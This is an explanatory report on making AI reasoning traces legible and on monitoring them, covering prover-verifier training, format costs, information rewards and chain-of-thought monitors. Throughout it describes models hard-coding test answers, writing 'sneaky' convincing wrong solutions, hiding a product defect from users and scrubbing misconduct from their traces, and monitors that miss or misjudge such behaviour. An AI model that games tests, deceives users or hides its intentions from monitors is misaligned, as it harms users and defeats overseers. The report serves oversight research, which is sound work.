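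The 13 participants each used Criticality for one decision and ChatGPT 5 Pro for another, and wrote a rationale for both. Raters who didn't know which tool a participant had used judged the rationales written with Criticality to be better. These ratings measure performance, so they are better evidence than participants' own preference for the tool. But a well-argued rationale can support a poor decision. Criticality also writes a summary of the recommendation with its evidence and trade-offs, and participants may have borrowed from it. Because the two products differ in other ways too, the comparison doesn't show how much the display itself helped.

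Before building the tool, Chang and colleagues showed early designs to five professionals who regularly make or advise on business decisions. All five preferred the structured layout to the traces they had seen in chatbots. One said it covered all the important aspects and left no blind spots, but a layout can't guarantee that. Four of the five wanted the tool to recommend specific fixes, and one preferred questions that prompted reflection. In the experiment on AI plans, however, a question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most.

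The finished tool has an "auto-fix" button that rewrites a weak part of the reasoning. If the user accepts the new text, a red warning can turn green. Someone in a hurry could clear every warning this way without thinking about any of them.

### When people trust the model less but keep its text

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) found that people trusted a model less when a display exposed weaknesses in its work, but found no increase in how much they corrected of what it wrote. The tool splits a model's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims. It then shows which of the answer's claims the papers support, which they don't, and which relevant claims from the papers the answer leaves out.

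Twenty-six researchers at NASA edited two drafts that a model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against criticism. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an interface with ordinary source citations for the other. They had about 20 minutes for each.

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
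| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (1 means an unedited draft) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Trust fell, but people edited the drafts no more than before. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail there was almost no correlation (0.06).

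Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest several explanations. Learning the interface may have taken time that participants needed for editing. People may have trusted the tool more because it showed the model's flaws, even as they trusted the model less. Or the tool may have reassured some people and alarmed others. Participants' comments support the first explanation. Over half mentioned the lack of time, many found the system slow, and one described the screen as cluttered. One participant admitted relying on the AI more because time was short.

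Another problem is that the reliance score measures how many words people changed, for any reason, not how well they checked the draft. A researcher who checked every claim, found them all correct and left the draft alone would get the same maximum score as one who checked nothing. A researcher who edited the style but missed every error would appear less reliant than either. One participant made no edits but did ask the model questions to verify its answers. The study therefore can't show whether PaperTrail improved people's checking.

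This is a pity, because the tool's approach to omissions is promising. It compares the answer with a list of claims from the source papers, rather than relying on the model's own list of constraints, so it can show what the answer leaves out. The list is itself incomplete, since the program that extracts the claims found 88% of those that people had marked in one collection of texts and 62% of the reference claims in another. The researchers could test whether the display helps by counting how many of the draft's unsupported claims and omissions remain after people edit it.

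## What is lost when a model's reasoning is made easier to read?

Displays like PaperTrail change how people see a text that a model has already written. Developers can also change the text itself by making the model reason in a fixed format, training it to write for a checker, or letting it reason freely and produce a separate account for the reader. A fixed format or training for a checker can make the answers worse, and the training may also teach the model to leave things out. A separate account leaves the reasoning unchanged, but the reader no longer sees that reasoning.

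### Reasoning in a fixed format

In 2024, Tam and colleagues had models reason in formats such as JSON, which puts text into named fields that software can read. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) puts the resulting loss in reasoning performance at 10% to 30%. One suggested cause is that a format can force the model to give its answer before it finishes reasoning.

Results from newer models are mixed. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems in JSON and three other formats, with hidden reasoning switched off. All six models with freely downloadable parameters scored lower on average when the prompt asked for a format, by about 1 to 7 percentage points. Of the four commercial models, GPT-5 nano lost about 5 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost nothing overall.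 GPT-5.4 nano gained 7 to 14 points on logic puzzles, apparently because the template led it to apply the clues more reliably.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a much larger loss for one of the same models. The table shows the share of hard mathematics problems that three models solved.

| Model | Told to think step by step | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
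| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The prose and JSON instructions specified the same content, including the known values, the approach and a check of each step, so the gap between the last two columns comes mostly from the format. Haiku lost points largely because it reached its length limit before finishing, but GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points when Fan gave it enough room to finish.

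The two papers probably disagree about Haiku because they used formats with different amounts of structure. For mathematics, Lee and colleagues required only a reasoning field and an answer field. Fan's format had many more fields. GPT-4o-mini solved 51% of the problems when it could use any valid JSON, but only 34% when it had to use the full set of fields. Intent-and-constraint steps, with five parts each, are closer to Fan's format, so they might make a small model much less accurate. Even a large model may lose some accuracy on very hard problems. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, a difference of seven problems in 133, which might be due to chance.

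Software can enforce a format by blocking any token that would break it. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that this blocking does not itself make answers worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 60%, a wrong answer in the correct format 20%, and outputs in the wrong format 20%. Blocking the last group raises the right answer's probability to 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. As long as the format allows the right answer, blocking can only make it more likely. Their tests on small and medium-sized models support this when the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Lee and colleagues likewise found that most of the loss appeared as soon as the prompt asked for a format.

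However, this argument holds only if the reasoning is already fixed. A rule about the reasoning itself, such as requiring the constraints before any calculation, can block good lines of thought as well as bad ones. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect of such rules can't be predicted in general.

Enforcing a format can also make bad reasoning look complete, so readers can't tell whether an answer is right by checking that every field is filled in. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that a small model may produce a wrong answer in a valid form. In Lee and colleagues' tests, enforcement raised the share of outputs in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy went from 57.3% to 55.7%.

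Models recover most of the lost accuracy if they reason first and format afterwards. Lee and colleagues compared answering directly in a required format with answering freely and then reformatting. Reformatting afterwards significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden trace before writing the formatted answer also helped. At most about 3% of the sentences in those traces mentioned anything about the format. A required format therefore reduces a reasoning model's accuracy only slightly, because it mainly affects the visible answer, but it also makes the hidden trace no easier to read.

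### Training a model to write for a checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did not impose a format. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Both belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the prover's initial training had used about 1,000 times as much computing power. The problems were school arithmetic with known answers. Training ran in rounds, each with three steps:

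1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each from earlier versions of the prover.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. Solutions from both roles go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that fooled one verifier is less likely to fool the next.

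The known answers keep the helpful role tied to correctness. When the researchers instead rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, the prover's accuracy eventually collapsed, and they ended each round when it fell below 20%.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) tested whether the training helped people by giving 75 paid checkers 45 seconds per solution and collecting about 16,000 judgements. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, included several approaches to each problem, and became largely unintelligible late in training. People made nearly twice as many errors checking these as checking less optimised solutions.

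Over successive rounds of prover-verifier training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the model's solutions. By the end, they judged the helpful solutions about as well as those the model wrote before this training. The method therefore kept solutions legible while the model got better at arithmetic, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained purely for right answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final scores as 60% and 80%, respectively.

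As in other tests with school arithmetic, the checkers could have worked out some answers themselves. The researchers also left out problems on which the model's solutions were all correct or all wrong, so the test provides little information about the easiest and hardest problems.

People became less accurate at checking sneaky solutions over the rounds. One such solution calculates how much paint to buy for 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and the rest follows correctly from that number. The drop in accuracy was measured in a pilot with ten checkers who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

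The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read, and one 10,000 times smaller led to weak provers that sometimes wrote nonsense. Nobody has shown which size best approximates a human reader, and the best size may differ between subjects such as arithmetic and contract law.

Kim and Lee trained a prover in a similar way with smaller models and found an even larger loss of accuracy. The prover solved 22.3% of the problems, compared with 57.0% for a model trained only to give correct answers. They note that their prover had to write its solution without working through the problem first, which may explain part of the gap.

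### Why rewarding a good-looking trace is risky

Rewarding a trace simply because it looks sound or shows no sign of misconduct is riskier. A model can earn that reward by behaving better, or by misbehaving as before without mentioning it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that this pressure can remove mentions of misconduct from the trace without stopping the misconduct. In the earlier example, the program would still contain the hard-coded test values, but the line revealing them would be gone from the trace.

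OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the trace to private thought, because training doesn't punish a model for what it writes there. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports two ways that rewarding only the output can still change the trace. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start writing safe-looking traces too. And if safe-looking traces tend to lead to safe-looking answers, rewarding the answers also reinforces the traces. The researchers found two changes to training that reduced the problem without hurting task performance.

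The same risk applies to structured steps. If a developer rewarded a model for marking every constraint as met, the model could earn the reward by listing only constraints that its result already meets. ReFIne's reward for complete sections poses less risk because it concerns layout rather than signs of misconduct, but it also doesn't measure whether the contents are true.

### Rewarding a trace for carrying information

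Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, propose rewarding a trace for how much it tells a reader about the model's output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the question, Z the trace and O the output, the formula is

I(O; Z | X) = average of [log P(O | X, Z) − log P(O | X)]

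The first term is the log probability of the output given the question and the trace, and the second is its log probability given only the question. To estimate the second, the researchers have the model write 16 traces for the same question and average the probability of the output over all of them. If a model answers 325 to the hall question, and 325 has a probability of 0.9 after the trace being scored and 0.3 on average over the 16, the trace scores log(0.9 / 0.3), or about 1.1. A trace scores zero if the output is as likely after it as it is on average over the 16.

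All these probabilities come from the model itself, so the calculation needs no monitor. It also needs no labels, because it doesn't depend on whether the output is right, wrong or a cheat. In one experiment, the training software accepted any negative number as a correct answer. Given a problem about melting snowballs, a model trained without the new reward wrote an ordinary-looking derivation ending in 1/2 and then answered −50. A model trained with the reward also derived 1/2, but gave that as its answer. The right answer was 1/5, so it was still wrong, but a reader would have known from the trace what it was going to answer.

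A high score doesn't guarantee that a trace reveals what a reviewer wants to know. If Y is whether the output cheats, the total splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

Only the first part concerns cheating. A trace could score well on the second part by describing the program's layout in detail, even if it never mentions that the program hard-codes its answers.

Anwar and colleagues trained small Qwen models on three tasks with loopholes: programming, mathematics, and translating mathematical statements into a formal language. In mathematics and translation, the traces became misleading even when the training rewarded only success at the task. Adding a reward for traces that looked innocent to a monitor made the traces more misleading on all three tasks. When the researchers also added the information reward, cheating stopped in programming, never started in mathematics,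 and continued less often in translation.

They then used the reward on finished models, with a penalty for changing the answers the model gives after a particular trace. One test used GPT-OSS-120B, both in its original form and after training that shortened its traces. GPT-5-mini scored the traces from 0 to 1 for legibility and for coverage (whether they contained the reasoning needed to reach the output).

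| Version of the model | Questions answered correctly | Legibility | Coverage | Median trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 886 tokens |
| Original, after information reward | 50% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 950 tokens |
| Shortened | 46% | 0.96 | 0.74 | 256 tokens |
| Shortened, after information reward | 46% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 598 tokens |

For the shortened model, the reward restored most of the lost coverage but more than doubled the median trace length. The original model's gains are small enough to be due to chance. Shortening a trace removed reasoning that a reader would need but barely changed its legibility, so a legibility score alone would not have shown this loss.

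Another test used a version of the same model that acted as a customer-service agent and had been trained to hide a product defect and keep the deception out of its trace. It denied the defect in 75.7% of cases and disclosed it in 11.8%. After training with the information reward, it disclosed the defect every time, and a monitor's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 100%. But because the model no longer denied the defect, a monitor that called every response honest would also have scored 100%, so the test doesn't show that the new traces would expose a lie.

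The reward also made Qwen3-32B carry out fewer harmful or deceptive requests, although nothing in the reward favoured refusing. The share it carried out in a test set fell from 34.2% to between 5% and 12%. This change may be welcome, but it makes the reward hard to use purely to reveal what a model was already doing.

None of these experiments tested human readers. The monitors were models, and GPT-5-mini scored legibility in place of a person. Roytburg and colleagues point out that researchers define legibility inconsistently and sometimes approximate it with an AI judge. This matters because the reward depends on what the model itself can predict from its trace, so it could in principle favour shorthand that only the model understands. Anwar and colleagues found anecdotal signs of this and suggest that a different model could measure the information instead.

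### Keeping the trace and writing a separate account

Given these costs, it makes sense to let the model reason freely and to give the reader a separate text. Bhambri and colleagues found that raw R1 traces were the best for training but were rated worst by people, which also suggests that one text may not serve both purposes well. Kirchner and colleagues proposed separating the two, and Kim and Lee tested the idea. They first trained a solver only for right answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. Accuracy was 57.0% for the solver and 56.9% for the translator. The rewritten solutions were generally shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test them with human readers.

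The paper calls the translator "faithful" when its final answer matches the solver's. This is a much weaker standard than faithfulness as defined in this report, since the translator could reach the same answer by an entirely different argument. If the solver guessed correctly, the translator might supply a sound proof, which would support the answer but misrepresent how the solver reached it.

Wrong answers are a greater worry. In theory, the translator is meant to make the solver's answer convincing, even when it is wrong. In practice, Kim and Lee penalised convincing accounts of wrong answers, but they could do so only because they had an answer key. Without one, a translator working on real questions could present a mistake more persuasively than the original trace did, or leave out the hesitation that would have warned a reader.

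Keeping the original trace makes it possible to find these failures. Each step of the readable account could link to the passages it came from, so someone who doubted the lunch cost in the meeting plan could check whether the trace included the second day. However, if a condition is missing, there is no passage to link to.

Auditors could also compare a random sample of accounts with their traces. If 1% of accounts omitted something important, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though the auditors would still have to recognise the omission. At half an hour per trace, the reading would take 150 hours, which is too much for an ordinary customer but feasible for a company or regulator.

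Rewards for clear writing should apply only to the account, so that the trace remains worth auditing. Using a separate model to write the account should help, because a single model that learns to write reassuring accounts may start writing reassuring traces too. This arrangement also takes more compute. Lee and colleagues estimate that answering and then reformatting roughly doubles the number of tokens.

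The largest providers already do part of this by showing a summary and keeping the trace. They could add the audit by letting an independent auditor read a sample of traces without publishing them, which would address some of their concerns about rivals copying their models.

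## Does the choice of format matter when another model reads the trace for the person?

Auditors can read a few hundred traces, but a large AI company's agents produce millions. Another model therefore does most of the reading and passes a small share on to people. Features that tire human readers, such as length, matter less when a model reads the trace. The format can still matter, because some layouts make it easier for a monitor to find what it is checking for.

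### From millions of records to one flag

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it had monitored its staff's coding agents for five months. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, the system screened tens of millions of records. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, and two safety and security teams reviewed them. Many of these conversations were deliberate tests. No real conversation triggered the highest alert. If each record took half an hour to read, even ten million would have taken about 6,000 people working full time for those five months.

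More staff would not fully solve the problem, because the work can be too hard for people to check. OpenAI considers it impractical, and perhaps impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages that now come before a person responds: probes that read the model's activations, a model that reviews its work, an agent that investigates, and another automated investigation. Several stages are useful when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of ten million records contain misconduct, and a monitor catches 90% of these but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would raise 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Staff who read every flagged record would find misconduct in fewer than 1% of them, and might start dismissing flags out of habit.

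The person judges the model's flag, an excerpt from the trace and the reason for the flag. For the earlier example of a program with hard-coded test values, a flag might read like this.

> The agent may be cheating on the tests. Excerpt: "The tests only check two values, so I could return those directly." Reason: the agent plans to pass the tests without solving the problem.

The next sentence of the trace might be "But that wouldn't help the user, so I'll write the real function." The excerpt would then be accurate but the reason for the flag would be wrong, and the reviewer couldn't know this without the surrounding text or the finished program. The reason is also a one-sided explanation by a model. In the exam study, people accepted wrong answers more often after reading one-sided explanations than two-sided ones. A flag that also included the innocent interpretation might similarly help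 a reviewer, although judging a flag is a different task.

Structured steps could help here without changing how the agent reasons, because the monitor writes the flag. The monitor could name the rule, quote the passage, link to its place in the trace and show the code that breaks the rule. A reviewer could then check each part separately. But no layout helps with misconduct the monitor misses, since the reviewer never sees it. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI disclosed that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, but that comparison covers only problems that somebody noticed.

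### The case for leaving the trace free-form

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* for monitoring and protecting free-form traces. They give two reasons why traces might reveal misconduct. On hard tasks, a model needs the text as working memory, as with the long calculations discussed earlier. On easier tasks, models often write down their intentions anyway. Models that cheated or sabotaged a task have written phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

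Training usually rewards the final answer and not the trace, so a trace can also contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Korbak and colleagues write that a chain of thought requested from an ordinary model, by contrast, is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the model's output. The same pressure applies to structured steps that a customer requests in the visible answer.

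Korbak and colleagues also worry that training the trace itself, for example to be short or neatly arranged, could make it less faithful. They don't rule out such training, because it might make models behave better, and a large improvement in behavior could justify a small loss of monitorability.

They take no position on whether companies should show traces to the public. Users could report problems they find in published traces, but publishing would also give the company a reason to train traces to look safe. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a brief from an industry body, declines to recommend disclosure for the same reason. Publishing traces would help users who want to check an answer, but might make the traces less useful to the staff who depend on monitors.

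Korbak and colleagues also caution against inferring too much from a clean trace. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, so the trace may contain nothing incriminating.

### What monitors gain from seeing the trace

In December 2025, OpenAI defined monitorability broadly, as how well a monitor can predict a chosen feature of an agent's behavior. The feature might be cheating or something harmless, such as whether the model used a particular theorem.

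OpenAI built 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments, of three kinds:

- The researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed.
- The task has only a few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor must identify the one the model took.
- The researchers can measure some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats, and the monitor must predict it.

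The researchers scored monitors with g-mean², which in its standard form is the detection rate multiplied by the share of cases without a fault that the monitor doesn't flag. Reader A from the earlier example would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the more suspicious reader B would score 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A monitor that flagged everything would score zero. Unlike overall accuracy, this score doesn't change with the share of faulty cases. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code for calculating it, along with most of the test data, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

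In almost every setting, monitors that saw the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Extra reasoning time also helped monitors more when they could see the trace. But monitors did very poorly on a test of whether a model's reasoning showed that it was trying to please the user.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A company that shortened its traces for human readers could therefore make its monitors less effective. OpenAI found that a smaller model run for longer can nearly match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though this takes more computing.

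The researchers also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. Monitors improved more when given both the new answer and the new trace than when given only the answer. This preliminary result suggests caution about replacing a trace with structured steps written for a reader. Such steps may be more like the follow-up answers than the traces, and contain less information useful to a monitor.

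All the readers in these comparisons were models. The results support giving the trace to a monitor, and people benefit indirectly if the monitor sends them better flags. But the results don't show that a person reading the same traces would catch more misconduct.

### Adding cues to a free-form trace

A developer can add some structure and keep the free-form text. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained models to insert three short markers, or cues, into their traces. The first comes before each new working answer, which is the answer the model would give if it had to stop at that point. After each working answer, the model inserts the second cue if it will keep reasoning or the third if it will stop. In the hall problem, the trace might open with a guess of 300 seats and later mark 335 as the new working answer.

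To create the training data, the researchers cut off existing traces after each step, added a sentence telling the model it was out of time, and recorded its answer. They inserted these answers and the cues into the original traces only where the answer had changed. They then fine-tuned the models on the edited traces. Asking for cues in the prompt had not worked, and neither had reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behaviour.

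They tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, in three environments: problems from a 2025 mathematics competition (AIME), a text game about preparing a meal (Cookingworld), and a game in which the player collects objects while avoiding hazards such as lava (Hazardworld). The cues did not make the models worse at these tasks. Qwen's AIME score rose from 62.5% to 69.2%, but that gain is equivalent to only two of the competition's 30 problems.

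A cue can also be used to control the model. When the researchers replaced the model's decision to continue with a stop cue, both models stopped every time in mathematics, but only 55% to 64% of the time in the cooking game. Attempts to make them continue succeeded in 31% to 34% of mathematics cases, and when Qwen did continue, it never changed its answer.

The monitors had different jobs in the three environments.

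| Environment and monitor | Without cues | With cues |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: a small model decides when to stop the reasoning | Training failed when it had to decide after every step | It cut up to 50% of the wasted text |
| Cooking game: the same kind of monitor | It never succeeded | It learned when to stop the reasoning |
| Hazard game: a small model classifies reasoning as leading to safe or unsafe actions | F1 score of 48% after training | F1 score of 60% after training |
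| Hazard game: fixed rules check each proposed action | Not applicable; the player succeeded 46% of the time with no monitor | The player succeeded 96% of the time |

Wasted text here means anything written after the right answer first appeared, or the whole trace if the right answer never appeared. The monitor saved the most when it saw only the successive answers and the number of lines between them, with none of the reasoning. When it saw the full text, it learned to stop the model just before the model would have stopped anyway. The answers-only format would be nearly useless to a person, who would have no reasoning to check.

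The small model that classified actions did better with cues at nine of the 11 points tested, but the researchers judged it too unreliable to use in either format. The fixed rules were almost perfect, with an F1 score of 99.54%. They checked each action that a cue revealed, and the system saved the latest safe one. If the trace ended in an unsafe action, the system used the saved action instead, or did nothing if there wasn't one. It recovered a safe action from over 80% of the traces that ended in an unsafe one.

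The jump from 46% to 96% overstates what the cues contributed, because the rules could have blocked unsafe final actions without them. The published comparison has no version that only blocks those actions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from recovering safe ones. Improving safety also lowered the average reward (before any penalty for breaking too many rules) from 4.64 to 3.99, presumably because the player collected fewer objects.

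This experiment is a useful partial test of intent-and-constraint steps. The cue exposed a result, and the constraint, such as staying one square away from lava, came from the game rather than the model, so the model could not pass the check by leaving it out, as it could with step-free access in the meeting plan. But every action in the game was short, and a program could test it. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied tasks with short answers, and they tested no human readers.

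### A monitor that failed and one that succeeded

In their paper on oversight, Li and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from monitorability and describe a case in which a monitor performed badly, more likely because of a problem with the monitor than with the trace. A developer who blamed the trace might try to make it more structured or more faithful.

Researchers tested a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 200 tasks that asked whether a piece of code had a security flaw. Probes could detect from the model's activations whether its reasoning included steps such as identifying a flaw, but classifiers given only the text did about as well. The researchers then suppressed the activation direction that a probe associated with identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions (p = 0.051). This is some evidence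 that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer, but it doesn't prove that the trace was faithful.

Three OpenAI models acted as a jury and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. It agreed with the human labels on 42% of the 59 held-out cases. Always guessing "correct" would have matched 53%. With so few cases, the jury may not be worse than always guessing "correct", but it did no better here. Two larger models gave similar results.

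In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside text would cause a program to write past the end of its memory. In the programming language C, a null character marks the end of a text, and the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same one, so the claimed flaw doesn't exist. The jury accepted the analysis unanimously, but two people rejected it.

Across the three models, the jury judged only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses to be incorrect. The researchers then required it to quote code as evidence for each condition that a flaw would need, which is much like pairing claims with evidence. The jury then made the opposite error and accepted almost nothing as correct. Requiring a structured judgement made it stricter but no better at telling correct analyses from incorrect ones.

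This is also the only result here that includes human readers. An independent expert who received the same material as the jury agreed moderately with the original human labels (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while agreement between the jury and either person was about 0.15. The material evidently contained information that experts could use and the jury could not. But the human readers were security experts with a reference answer, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary users, and the study did not compare formats.

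The second case study had the opposite result. The DeepSeek model answered 398 exam questions with and without a claim that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. The claim led it to choose that option in 112 cases. Li and colleagues gave a GPT-5.4 monitor 22 cases, half of them with changed answers, and it classified all 22 correctly.

The researchers then looked for a compact mechanism behind the change. They copied activations from the run without the claim into the run with it, to see whether changing a particular place in the network would restore the original answer. In seven such tests, they found no place that did this reliably. The influence may be spread across the network, or the tests may not have been good enough to locate it.

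The monitor's perfect score doesn't show that the traces were faithful or even useful. The monitor was also given the correct answer, and all the changed cases ended in the wrong option, so a rule that didn't use the trace would have scored 22 out of 22 too.

The two studies show that a monitor can fail on a trace that has a real connection to the answer, and can succeed without using the trace. Success or failure at one link between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict therefore can't replace evidence about another link. Li and colleagues propose that researchers state whether they tested or assumed each link. In their example of a university that uses the model as a tutor, the evidence supports using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but it doesn't support showing students the trace as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

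### Traces may become less informative

Reading traces helps only if models keep putting useful information in them. In OpenAI's December 2025 study, monitorability barely declined over two large reinforcement learning runs, and it rose at the start. But two runs are little evidence, and the company warned that much larger ones might have a different effect.

By November 2026, the outlook had worsened. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI predicted that more intelligent models would be harder to monitor through their traces. They based this on two indirect measures, which they call imperfect. The first is how well a model can solve problems without writing a chain of thought. Some architecture changes and better text prediction improved this ability. The second is how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can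 increase this control.

The finding on control differs from OpenAI's report in March that models had little control over their traces, and that this control declined as models received more training after the initial stage. The results may differ because they come from different models and kinds of training.

Other evidence supports the November study. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the Institute's pre-release tests of models. The decline may be partly reversible, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) found that rewarding informative traces improved monitorability.

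None of these studies measured human readers, but a decline would affect them too. A reviewer can't find an intention in an excerpt if the model never wrote it down, and rearranging the trace into structured steps can't supply it. The monitoring model would then have to base its flags more on what the agent did. For a coding agent, people might have to return to thousands of lines of code, which were too many for them to review.
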